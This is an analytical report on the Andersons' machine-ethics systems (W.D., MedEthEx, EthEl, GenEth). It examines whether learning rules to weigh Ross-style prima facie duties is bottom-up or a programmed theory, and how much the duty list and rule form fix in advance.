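# Learning how to weigh moral duties: is it bottom-up machine ethics or a programmed theory in disguise?

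## The systems, and what "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to build machines which take moral considerations into account when they act or give advice. Some of these machines start with a list of moral duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people. A single action can satisfy one duty and violate another, so they also need a rule for resolving conflicts. The designers use a learning program to find this rule instead of writing it themselves. Experts in ethics judge some example cases, and the program searches for a rule that fits their verdicts. We can call this technique duty-weighting induction.

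Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, developed the best-known examples with co-authors. They published four systems between 2004 and 2014: W.D., MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth.

Researchers usually sort machine ethics designs into three groups. A top-down design implements a moral theory that someone chose in advance. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its ethics from cases, feedback or experience, without a theory as its structure. A hybrid combines parts of both. Researchers have placed the Andersons' systems in all three groups. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 ethical machines and classifies W.D., MedEthEx and GenEth as hybrids, but EthEl as top-down. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) lists all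 four as bottom-up. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) uses GenEth as its first example of a bottom-up approach.

| System | Year | Purpose | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Badea | Chaput and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W.D. | 2004 | Moral dilemmas in general | Hybrid | Bottom-up | – |
| MedEthEx | 2006 | Advice for health workers whose patient refuses treatment | Hybrid | Bottom-up | – |
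| EthEl | 2008 | Medication reminders in eldercare | Top-down | Bottom-up | – |
| GenEth | 2014 | Working out principles for many domains | Hybrid | Bottom-up | Bottom-up |

Some of this may be due to haste. Badea's label comes from one sentence of a literature review, which also cites an unrelated author for MedEthEx, apparently by mistake. Tolmeijer and colleagues were more careful. Two computer scientists assessed the implementation of every system, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They then sent a draft to 45 authors whose systems it covered. Eighteen replied, and the team changed six entries across four papers. Yet their survey is the one that classifies EthEl differently from the three related systems. The labels seem to depend on what counts as a moral theory and on which part of a system is being classified.

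### Ross's duties and the problem of conflict

The idea behind the systems comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), whose book *The Right and the Good* appeared in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), the most innovative element of Ross's theory is the notion of a prima facie duty. This is an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for coffee and finds an injured cyclist on the way. The promise is a reason to walk on, and the injury is a reason to stop. If stopping is right, the promise still counts, but the injury outweighs it. Ross, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, adds that these are not strictly duties, only "things that tend to be our duty".

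Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, give Ross's list of seven, which Ross regarded as open to change:

- fidelity: keep your promises and the agreements you entered freely
- reparation: make up for the wrongs you have done
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights
- beneficence: bring about as much good as you can
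- nonmaleficence: cause as little harm as you can
- self-improvement: develop your own talents and abilities

They read the list as combining the best of several older theories. The first four duties are Kantian in spirit. Beneficence and nonmaleficence come from the utilitarian principle, which Ross split in two so that avoiding harm could count for more than doing good. This is how the theory avoids approving of killing one person to save five. Self-improvement preserves what is true in ethical egoism, that people owe something to themselves.

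Seven duties will often conflict, and Ross describes two simpler theories that address such conflicts. On Kant's view, certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, allow no exception for the sake of other duties, such as relieving distress, so the person in the example walks past the cyclist. On the view of G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, the only duty is to produce good, so every apparent conflict comes down to which action produces more of it. Ross rejected both views. Lecture notes from Sacramento State's *Ethical Intuitionism (Ross)* give two principles in their place: when two duties conflict, act on the more compelling one, and when three or more do, choose the action with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. These principles specify which comparison to make but give no method for finding out whether one duty is more compelling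 than another.

Anderson and colleagues read Ross as relying on intuition to decide which duty matters most. They object that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing by declaring the duty that supports it the most important. They also argue that, without a decision procedure, Ross's theory can fail all four of the standards they set for any theory of right action: consistency, completeness, practicality and agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

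The charge of inconsistency looks weak. It rests on dilemmas in which one duty makes an action right and another makes the same action wrong. But if prima facie duties are only tendencies, they can oppose each other without contradiction, as forces do. The charge of incompleteness is harder to answer. Someone could know all seven duties and every fact of the case and still not know what to do, and a computer program in that position cannot use intuition to decide.

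Ross may not have wanted the gap filled. Markosian (2009) points out in *Rossian Minimalism* that it is far from obvious how Ross intended to use prima facie duties. He may have wanted a unified theory that states necessary and sufficient conditions for an action's being right, or he may have been a pluralist who thought no interesting theory of that sort existed. If he wanted a unified theory, a learned rule for conflicts supplies a missing piece of it. If he was a pluralist, the rule is an addition he would have thought misguided, and calling the resulting program an implementation of Ross is a stretch.

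### From weights to learned rules

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, is named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and implements the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. It does not learn, and it does not use Ross's theory. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, on a scale from 2 to –2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for everyone affected. If an action is very likely to please one person somewhat (1 × 0.8) and somewhat likely to displease another very much (–2 × 0.5), it scores –0.2, which is worse than doing nothing. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a human could, but objected that the theory can permit violating one person's rights for the sake of a greater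 total of net pleasure.

W.D., which appeared alongside Jeremy in 2004, replaces Jeremy's single principle with Ross's seven duties. In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the program as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of duty satisfaction. To score an action, it multiplies the degree to which the action satisfies or violates each duty by that duty's weight, then adds the results. Outwardly, this resembles Jeremy with seven quantities instead of one. Tolmeijer and colleagues class both programs under optimisation, which means picking the best value that a predetermined formula yields, and they report no evaluation of W.D.

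By 2006 the Andersons had given up on weights. Anderson and colleagues argued that nobody knows in advance how duties relate to each other, for instance whether they form an order or whether some subsets behave differently from others. They thought a list of linear weights could not express such relationships. They wanted a method that could learn from cases both the form of the relationship and its strength. They modelled it on reflective equilibrium, a procedure from the philosopher John Rawls. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article by the Andersons in Philosophy Now, describes the cycle as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases, and repeating until the principle agrees with intuition.

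MedEthEx, the first system to work this way, takes its duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard text in medical ethics with four principles: nonmaleficence, beneficence, justice and respect for the patient's autonomy. Anderson and colleagues chose the field partly because four duties are easier to manage than seven, and partly because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more often than ethicists in other applied fields do. This agreement matters because the system can learn a rule only to the extent that the experts agree on the answers.

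The program deals with one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Justice is not at issue, which leaves three duties. The Andersons' way of describing cases allows only 18 versions of the dilemma, and the program learned from four of them. It learned a decision principle, a rule for when one action is ethically preferable to another. The rule is roughly that the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and either harm or a large loss of benefit is at stake.

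MedEthEx consists of two programs, a trainer and an adviser. An ethicist describes a case to the trainer, rates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and enters the correct action. The trainer then revises the decision principle to fit. A health worker answers the adviser's questions about a new case, and the adviser applies the decision principle without revising it.

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which produces a set of explicit logical rules. In a textbook example, the learner receives facts about who is whose parent, some pairs of people who are grandparent and grandchild (the positive examples), and some pairs who are not (the negative examples). It has to find rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. It might learn that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. This rule is a Horn clause, which has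 one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. When several clauses have the same conclusion, satisfying any one of them is enough. In MedEthEx, the relation to learn is "supersedes", which holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable to the second. How well each action does on each duty is represented by one of a few whole numbers. People can read the finished rules, and a program can check them for consistency across all cases, which was part of the attraction for Anderson and colleagues. Usually, many different sets of rules fit the same examples.

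EthEl, which followed in 2008, decides when to remind an elderly patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report to the overseer. The overseer, probably a doctor, enters when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to reach its maximum. EthEl weighs the same three duties as MedEthEx and reuses the principle that MedEthEx learned, with "remind" or "report" replacing "try again", so it does no moral learning of its own. This may explain why surveys classify its technique differently. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes EthEl, like MedEthEx, as an application of inductive logic programming, while Tolmeijer and colleagues list it under optimisation. The first description fits how EthEl's rule was learned and the second what the program does when it runs.

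GenEth, the last of the four, is a tool for making such principles in any field. The Andersons used it to derive principles for several domains where autonomous systems might operate. GenEth still uses inductive logic programming but no longer starts from a published list of duties. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, had already proposed that a machine could also learn the duties and the morally relevant features of a dilemma through a dialogue with ethicists.

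### The goal or the machinery

The labels are about as old as the systems. The AAAI (2005), an association of AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics that autumn. The symposium's contents list includes both the Andersons' paper on their first two programs and *Machine Morality: Bottom-up and Top-down Approaches for Modeling Human Moral Faculties*. In the same year, Allen, Smit and Wallach set out the scheme of top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches that most later authors cite, in *Artificial Morality*. They treated the three as strategies, each with its own criteria for success, and thought that top-down and bottom-up approaches capture different sides of a mature moral sense.

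Later authors define the terms in overlapping but slightly different ways. Tolmeijer and colleagues distinguish them by where the moral knowledge comes from. Top-down designers assume that people already have enough of it and translate it into a program, while bottom-up designers assume that a machine can learn it from enough correctly labelled data. Chaput and colleagues emphasise more what the designer does, who either formalises a principle from moral philosophy (top-down) or lets the system learn from experience (bottom-up). In their version of a hybrid, the system learns within the constraints of an existing ethical framework.

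Each approach also has a standard objection. Chaput and colleagues object to top-down designs because their rules can conflict and a fixed set of rules cannot adapt to new situations or changing morals. Tolmeijer and colleagues write in their survey that a machine built bottom-up may learn the wrong rules or fail on cases unlike its training data. They say the difficulty with hybrids is fitting the two kinds of part together.

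In a lecture, Wallach (2007), one of the scheme's three originators, drew the line in a different and more useful place. He described the top-down approach as the imposition of ethical theories. Bottom-up systems have goals or standards that they try to meet or learn about, but the standards "don't necessarily specify the control architecture", which is the part of a system that takes it from a description of the situation to a choice of action. On this account, a bottom-up system may contain a good deal of moral theory, as long as the theory is used to set the goal and not to specify the control architecture.

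Utilitarianism can be used in either a top-down or a bottom-up system, so knowing which theory a system contains is not enough to classify it. Jeremy is top-down because the program chooses by carrying out the utilitarian calculation. In a simulation where thousands of simple agents live together, a designer could instead let those agents reproduce whose behaviour adds most to everyone's happiness. That system would be bottom-up because the theory is used only to score the agents, and whatever goes on inside the survivors is the product of selection. Wallach counts evolution of this kind among the inspirations for bottom-up work, together with developmental psychology, theories of learning and even an engineer's fine-tuning of a system towards a specified goal, though he doubts that anyone could easily specify "survival of the most moral" as a goal.

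The distinction also explains much of the disagreement about how to classify the Andersons' systems. A reader who asks whether a system learned its rule from judged cases will call MedEthEx and GenEth bottom-up. Badea's review has headings only for bottom-up and top-down approaches, so a system classified by its learning has to go under bottom-up. Chaput and colleagues do have a hybrid category, but they describe GenEth as learning directly from ethicists' decisions and do not mention its duties. A reader who looks only at the running program will see EthEl apply a fixed principle and call it top-down, as Tolmeijer and colleagues do. By that standard, the advising half of MedEthEx ought to be top-down as well. A reader who notices both the duties and the learning will call the systems hybrid. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) includes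 both features in its summary, which describes MedEthEx and EthEl as using machine learning to implement Beauchamp and Childress's principles.

Wallach's distinction shows what is odd about these systems, although it does not clearly classify them either. In the bottom-up pattern, a theory may set the goal while the machinery takes shape through learning. MedEthEx nearly reverses this. Its goal is to match experts' verdicts on particular cases, and no explicit theory dictates those verdicts. The duties are part of the machinery, because every case that goes into the program and every rule that comes out has to be written in terms of them. But the learned rule is also part of the machinery, and the designers did not write it. A single label for the whole system therefore hides how much of the machinery was already in place when learning began. This report calls that part the scaffold. It consists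 of the duties, the direction in which each one counts, the scale for measuring them and the form that a rule may take.

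## Where the list of duties comes from

Of the four systems, only W.D. starts from Ross's duties. MedEthEx and EthEl weigh three duties: beneficence and nonmaleficence, which are on Ross's list, and respect for autonomy, which is not. They omit Ross's other five duties. GenEth starts with no duties.

### A list from a textbook

Besides the short list and the agreement among biomedical ethicists, Anderson and colleagues had three more reasons for choosing Beauchamp and Childress. One team member had a background in the field, and health workers would usually have the information to judge whether a duty is at stake and how strongly. The team also saw a pressing need for advice, since medical research keeps creating new dilemmas and the baby boomers were beginning to age. These are sensible reasons for picking a first project, but they don't show that the list is complete.

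Susan Anderson gives a better reason in the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). People who work in medical ethics, she says, agree on using these principles to frame their discussions. She counts the principles as prima facie duties because they come with no principle for deciding cases where they conflict. MedEthEx's list of duties therefore came from a professional consensus, and the interpretation of them as prima facie duties came from Ross's theory.

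Choosing a duty also involves defining it. Anderson and colleagues explain that respect for autonomy reflects a shift away from paternalism, towards giving patients a more active role. In their account, a patient's decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. The decision must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears or values that will probably change over time.

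Applying this definition takes a good deal of moral judgement, such as deciding whether a fear is irrational or whether a value will last. In the training cases, a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs is treated as fully autonomous, and accepting the refusal scores 2. Accepting a refusal of medication based on a false rumour scores only 1, because that patient's decision is not considered fully autonomous. MedEthEx receives only these numbers, not the judgements behind them.

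A fixed list also limits which facts can affect the answer. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment because of a false rumour, and the doctor promises not to bring the treatment up again. MedEthEx recommends trying again to change the patient's mind, because the refusal is not fully autonomous and going without the treatment would do some harm. An ethicist might think the doctor should keep the promise, but MedEthEx has nowhere to record it, so the case gets the same numbers and the same answer as it would without the promise.

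In 2006, Anderson and colleagues expected legal, business and journalistic ethics each to have its own set of duties. Three years later, in Philosophy Now, the Andersons acknowledged that their work had assumed a particular set of duties and a narrow range of degrees. They planned to drop both assumptions and start from a commitment to "at least one duty", which they regarded as no more than a commitment to ethics.

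### How GenEth builds its list

GenEth carries out this plan. The system has "no a priori knowledge" of which features, degrees and duties matter in a given field (Anderson and Anderson 2014), but it does have a format for representing them. A feature is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Its degree is a whole number that records how far it is present (positive) or absent (negative). Every feature comes with one duty, either to maximise it or to minimise it. An action satisfies a duty to maximise to the same degree as the feature is present, and the sign is reversed for a duty to minimise.

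The ethicist begins a session by describing a type of dilemma and its two possible actions. At first, the system's principle ranks all actions equally. The ethicist then enters a particular case, names the features that matter in it, rates the degree of each feature in each action, and marks one action as better. From this, the system infers whether to maximise or minimise each feature. It adds any new duties to its vocabulary, updates the earlier cases to include them, and searches again for a decision principle that fits all the verdicts.

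Anderson and Anderson illustrate the procedure with a car that can take over from its driver. The driver is speeding, not staying in lane or about to hit something, and the question is whether the car should take control. Their first four cases build up the vocabulary as follows:

| Case | Situation | Better action | Change to the vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave the driver in control | Adds prevention of collision, staying in lane and respect for driver autonomy, each from –1 to 1 |
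| 2 | The driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | None |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | Adds keeping within the speed limit and prevention of imminent harm to persons, each from –1 to 1 |
| 4 | The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, cannot change lanes, and has a vehicle close behind that would hit the car | Take control | Widens prevention of collision and prevention of imminent harm to a range from –2 to 2 |

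The list grows from nothing to five duties over three cases. The ethicist names the features, so the step from a verdict to a duty looks most like moral learning. According to Anderson and Anderson, the system infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action or absent from the worse one. It infers a duty to minimise a feature if it is absent from the better action or present in the worse one.

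In Case 1, this works for autonomy. Leaving the driver in control scores 1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, and taking control scores –1. The two actions score the same on everything else, so if leaving the driver in control is better, respect for autonomy must count in favour of an action. But both actions score 1 for prevention of collision and –1 for staying in lane, so we cannot tell from the verdict whether either of those features counts for or against an action. Taken literally, the inference rule calls for both maximising and minimising each of them, but the system ends up with duties to maximise both features.

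Case 3 is a bigger problem. The better action is to let the driver speed to the hospital, and keeping within the speed limit is absent from that action. By the stated rule, the system should acquire a duty to *minimise* keeping within the speed limit, but Anderson and Anderson report a duty to maximise it. That is the sensible duty, but it cannot have come from the verdict in this case. The same thing would happen in any real conflict of duties, because the better action does worse on at least one duty and the rule gets the direction of that duty backwards.

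Presumably the ethicist supplied the direction, or corrected it in the dialogue box where GenEth displays each case's features and duties for confirmation. Feature names such as "prevention of collision" and "respect for driver autonomy" also help, because they already describe things a car should do more of.

A more careful inference could recover most of the directions from the verdicts in the full example's six cases. Case 1 establishes that autonomy counts in favour of an action. In Case 2, taking control is better even though it does worse on autonomy. The only other difference is that it keeps the car in its lane, so staying in lane must count in favour too. Taking control is also better in Case 5, where the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason, and in Case 6, where there is a person in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. The same reasoning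 settles the direction of the speed limit from Case 5 and of imminent harm from Case 6.

Prevention of collision is the only feature whose direction the verdicts don't settle. The two actions differ on it only in Case 4, where the difference in harm could explain the verdict by itself. Verdicts can therefore help determine the direction of a duty, but only after someone has named the features and given them degrees, and only if each feature counts the same way in every case.

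### What a contradiction can show

Anderson and Anderson also describe how contradictions between cases make the vocabulary grow. Suppose an ethicist thinks the car should leave a mildly speeding driver alone but take over from one far above the limit. On a scale from –1 to 1, both drivers score –1 for keeping within the limit. The system then has two cases with identical numbers and opposite verdicts. An action cannot be right in one case and wrong in another that is ethically identical, so if both verdicts are correct, the description has left something out. Either one case has a feature that the other lacks, or they differ in degree and the scale is too coarse to show it.

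Here the ethicist would widen the scale, so that mild speeding stays at –1 and serious speeding becomes –2. For the doctor who made a promise, the ethicist would instead add a feature, which would add a duty like Ross's duty of fidelity to the list. This is a clear advantage over MedEthEx, which could not have represented the promise no matter how many cases an ethicist entered.

However, none of the four steps that Anderson and Anderson work through involves a contradiction. In Case 3, the ethicist names two new features. In Case 4, the ethicist widens the ranges, but the earlier verdicts do not require this. On the old scale, taking control in Case 4 would score two points better on imminent harm, two points worse on autonomy and the same on everything else. No earlier case has that profile. Case 6 does, but its verdict is also to take control, so there would be no contradiction. The example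 shows that the vocabulary can grow, but not that contradictions between cases cause this.

GenEth can reliably detect a contradiction when one occurs, which would help an ethicist who has entered dozens of cases and forgotten most of the details. But it cannot determine whether the contradiction comes from a wrong verdict, a missing feature or a scale that is too coarse. It also has no standard for judging the ethicist's explanation. If the ethicist replied that one of the cars was red, that would also remove the contradiction, and the program would start inferring whether there is a duty to maximise or minimise redness.

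Contradictions also reveal only some of the gaps in a list. No contradiction will prompt users to add a missing feature unless someone enters two cases that differ only in that feature. Users can also add, rename and delete features in the interface without entering any cases, so an ethicist could type in all of Beauchamp and Childress's principles at the start and use GenEth much like MedEthEx.

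### Discovery or elicitation

The Andersons present this process as a method of discovery, and they call it machine learning in the subtitle of their 2011 chapter. In Philosophy Now, they had treated even the number of duties as something to be settled by the method. If there turned out to be only one duty, it would be absolute, but two or more that could compete would establish that people have several prima facie duties to weigh.

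They could also argue that MedEthEx seems to have discovered something. They believe nobody had stated the principle it learned, even though ethicists already agreed about the cases. People can agree on verdicts without being able to state the principle behind them, and making that principle explicit adds to what they know. Anderson and Anderson also argue that when ethicists disagree, GenEth reveals whether they see different features in a case, assign those features different degrees, or weigh them differently.

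The alternative view is that the system elicits a theory the ethicist already holds. The Andersons give this view some support in Philosophy Now, where they describe the principle MedEthEx learned as "clearly implicit" in the ethicists' judgements. But the learned principle still adds something to the verdicts, because several principles would fit the same four cases and the program has to select one. GenEth adds nothing comparable to the list of features, because a feature enters the system only when a person names it.

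Susan Anderson's comments in Anderson and colleagues' interview also fit this view. She argues that applied ethicists who know the field should take part in the learning because they have expertise that others lack, which makes sense if the aim is to draw out what experts know. The driving example fits too, since Anderson and Anderson list all five features before they present the first case, and nobody in the example finds another.

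The method also could not establish how many duties there are. A utilitarian using GenEth could name a single feature, net good, and widen the scale whenever two cases clash, giving the better action a higher score. One duty would then fit every verdict. An ethicist who instead resolved clashes by adding features would get a long list of duties from the same verdicts.

Michael Anderson comes close to conceding this in the interview. He grants that utilitarians might call net good the only ethically relevant feature, and he defends a longer list because it may help illuminate the reasoning behind a decision. That is a good reason to include more features, but it concerns explanation and could not be derived from any set of verdicts. The list of driving duties raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Keeping within the speed limit matters largely because speeding endangers people, which the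 duty to prevent harm already covers. Another ethicist might have treated speed as evidence of danger and left it off the list.

Some duties come from a robot's purpose rather than from cases or contradictions. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine an eldercare robot with a prima facie duty to maintain itself, which sends it back to its charger when its batteries run low. Neither Ross nor Beauchamp and Childress list such a duty. Michael Anderson later explained to the interviewers that it does not give the robot any moral status. It is meant to keep the robot able to fulfil its other duties to its user. This is a plausible argument for a new duty, but a designer could make it before seeing any verdicts.

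The format is also less neutral than an empty list makes it seem. Anderson and Anderson leave the features, degrees and duties open "to minimize bias", but they require an ethical theory as a formal foundation and choose the theory of prima facie duties. An ethicist using GenEth can decide which duties there are, but not whether ethics consists of such duties.

Elicitation therefore seems the better description of how GenEth gets its list, though the process need not be trivial. An ethicist who has to explain two clashing verdicts may realise that a promise mattered all along, something they had never put into words. The ethicist would be the one making this discovery. A transcript of such a session would be much better evidence for the Andersons' claim than the driving example.

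### How Ross thought people come to know the duties

Ross's account of where his own list came from also begins with particular cases. In the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, he writes that people first see the prima facie rightness of an individual act, such as keeping one particular promise, and then of another act of the same type. Once they are mature enough to think in general terms, they grasp that keeping any promise is prima facie right.

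Ross compares learning our duties to learning arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then finds the same with balls on a wire. By reflecting on such discoveries, the child comes to see that two and two make four. Ross calls the duties self-evident, though not obvious from birth, because someone who is mature enough and has given a duty enough attention needs no proof of it and no evidence beyond the duty itself. *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, describes his list as incomplete, so there may be other duties we could grasp in the same way.

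On this account, the list has a bottom-up origin in human thought, but that does not make a machine that uses it bottom-up. Bentham may well have arrived at utilitarianism by reflecting on particular pleasures and pains, which by the same reasoning would make Jeremy bottom-up, although it only carries out a utilitarian calculation. Because most moral theories come from people who have thought about cases, the distinction between top-down and bottom-up is useful only if it concerns how the machine gets its ethics, and MedEthEx got its duties as a finished list.

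GenEth is closer to Ross's description because it also moves from particular cases to general duties, but it starts from a different kind of judgement. According to Ross, a person first sees that an act is prima facie right because it keeps a promise, whatever else may be true of the act. GenEth is given a verdict about which of two actions is better, all things considered. Ross thought that people can be certain of the general duties but can have only a probable opinion about what they ought to do in a particular situation, so GenEth would have to derive the more certain knowledge from the less certain.

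This explains the trouble with the speed limit in Case 3. A person can judge that the driver should keep speeding to the hospital and still see that speeding is bad in one respect. The overall verdict does not include that second judgement, so the system cannot extract it from that case. Someone has to supply it separately, or other cases have to make up for its absence.

The cases also play a different role in the two accounts. For Ross, particular promises lead a person to see a necessary truth, which no later case can overturn. In GenEth, a duty is no more secure than the ethicist's descriptions of the cases, and the ethicist can delete the duty at any time. That makes GenEth easier to correct, but it also means the system has nothing corresponding to the insight on which Ross's account depends.

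The duties are therefore part of the scaffold in W.D., MedEthEx and EthEl, but not in GenEth, where the ethicist adds them along with the cases. The list is still not bottom-up for the machine, because it is the ethicist who looks at a particular act and sees what matters about it, as Ross describes.

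## What the form of the rule settles before any case is seen

A list of duties does not determine how the duties combine. In all four systems, the designers narrowed the possibilities before any ethicist gave a verdict, by choosing the form of the rule. W.D. can learn only a set of weights. MedEthEx and GenEth can learn only rules built from minimum requirements, and EthEl applies a rule of that kind.

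### Actions, cases and rules as numbers

MedEthEx describes an action by three whole numbers, one each for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. Each number runs from –2 for a serious violation to 2 for maximal satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would prevent severe harm but bring no other benefit, and the refusal is not fully autonomous. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores (2, 0, –1), and accepting the refusal scores (–2, 0, 1).

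The program compares the two actions by subtracting one set of numbers from the other. The results, called duty differentials, show how much better or worse one action does on each duty. For trying again rather than accepting, they are (4, 0, –2). GenEth works in the same way, with one number for each feature the ethicist has named.

A decision principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound for every differential. One action is preferable to another if its differentials reach all the bounds in at least one clause. In the notation that Anderson and Anderson use for GenEth, where Δd is the differential for duty d, a clause has the form "Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and …", and "or" joins the clauses. MedEthEx learned four:

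| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least –1 | at least –3 | at least –1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least –2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least –2 |

In the example, trying again satisfies clause 3, because 4 is at least 1 and –2 is at least –2. Accepting has the opposite differentials, (–4, 0, 2), which satisfy none of the clauses. The health worker should therefore try again.

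Every rule of this form is monotone, which means that satisfying a duty more never counts against an action. Suppose an action satisfies a clause, and we change the case so that the action does better on one duty. That duty's differential rises and the others stay the same. Every differential still meets its lower bound, so the action still satisfies the clause.

Conversely, a rule of this form can reproduce any monotone set of verdicts on a finite number of cases. We can build it by writing one clause for each case, using the better action's differentials as the lower bounds. So once we have the differentials, monotonicity is the only restriction that the form places on the verdicts.

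Anderson and colleagues mention this property when they discuss clause 1. If an action is preferable in a training case, it is also preferable in any case where its differentials are at least as high, and they call this a "commonsense inference". It is still an assumption, which the designers made when they chose to allow only lower bounds. Inductive logic programming could also have produced rules with upper bounds, such as "harm of at most 2", which need not be monotone.

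A rule based on differentials also cannot distinguish between some cases. If one action prevents severe harm (2) and the other prevents some harm (1), the differential is 1. If one action causes some harm (–1) and the other causes severe harm (–2), the differential is again 1. An ethicist who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it might want to treat these cases differently. The problem does not arise in MedEthEx's own dilemma, where the two actions always have opposite scores for harm and benefit.

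### How many sets of verdicts the form excludes

MedEthEx's dilemma is small enough that we can count how many sets of verdicts the form of the rule leaves open. The calculation is this report's own, not the Andersons'. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, the harm at stake is none, some or severe, and the possible benefit is none, some or significant, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases. Each case has two possible verdicts, "accept" or "try again", so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of verdicts.

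Most of these are not monotone. In a monotone set, if trying again is right in one case, it is also right when more harm or benefit is at stake or when the refusal is less autonomous. We can count such sets by recording, for each of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the number of autonomy levels (0, 1 or 2) at which trying again is right. This number must never fall as harm or benefit increases.

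This is the same problem as counting the ways to stack cubes in the corner of a 3 × 3 × 2 box so that the stacks never get taller away from the corner. The mathematician Percy MacMahon found a formula for it. For this box, we multiply the fractions (i + j + 1)/(i + j – 1) for all whole numbers i and j from 1 to 3, which gives 175.

Twenty of the 175 sets can also be ruled out, which leaves 155. In two of the 18 cases, neither harm nor benefit is at stake, so accepting does better on autonomy and the actions tie on everything else. If a rule made trying again preferable with differentials of (0, 0, –2), it would also have to make accepting preferable, because accepting has the higher differentials (0, 0, 2), and so it would rank each action above the other. Each of the 20 sets includes "try again" in at least one of these two cases.

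The form allows only 155 of the 262,144 possible sets of verdicts, so it excludes more than 99.9% of them. Picking out one set from 262,144 takes 18 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, while picking out one from 155 takes only about 7.3. The form therefore supplies about 10.7 of the 18 bits before the program receives any cases.

These figures count the excluded sets of verdicts but don't measure their moral importance. Most of these sets are absurd. Nobody needs an ethicist's verdicts to reject, for example, a set in which the health worker should try again when some harm is at stake but accept when the harm is severe and everything else is the same, and should do the reverse for benefits.

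The 155 remaining sets still include very different views of medicine. One is that health workers should accept every refusal. Another is that they should challenge every refusal when any harm or benefit is at stake, even if the patient has understood everything and decided freely. This is the most important disagreement in the dilemma, and the form of the rule does not settle it at all.

The form of the rule excludes some views that a reasonable person might hold. An ethicist might think that a doctor should try again when a patient refuses treatment for a moderately harmful condition, but should not press one who refuses life-saving treatment, because it would be cruel to argue with someone about their own death. On that view, more harm can count against trying again, which MedEthEx could not learn from any number of cases.

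### Why the Andersons gave up weights

W.D. uses a simpler form of rule, a weighted sum. According to *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* (Luthra, 2018), every weight starts at 1, and the program adjusts the weights as the user enters verdicts. It uses least mean squares, a standard method that changes each weight in proportion to the program's error and to the value the weight multiplies.

Luthra describes nothing that would stop a weight from falling below zero, so W.D. could apparently learn that a duty counts against an action. This makes the form of its rule less restrictive than MedEthEx's, though it is more restrictive in requiring each point on a duty to have the same value in every case.

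Anderson and Anderson write that they proved formally that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. MedEthEx's four training cases are enough for a short proof. Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The better action must have the higher weighted sum, so each case gives one inequality:

| Treatment refused | Better action | Its differentials | Condition on the weights |
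| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection | Accept | (–4, –4, 3) | 3a > 4n + 4b |
| Drug for the symptoms of a virus | Accept | (0, –2, 2) | a > b |
| Chemotherapy for incurable cancer | Try again | (2, 2, –2) | n + b > a |
| Surgery for a growth on the face | Try again | (0, 4, –2) | 2b > a |

The chemotherapy case requires 4n + 4b to be greater than 4a, and the antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b. Together they require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. But the virus case requires a to be greater than b, and the surgery case requires 2b to be greater than a, so 2a must be greater than a, which is possible only if a is positive. No set of weights can satisfy all four conditions, so W.D.'s training method would never get all four cases right.

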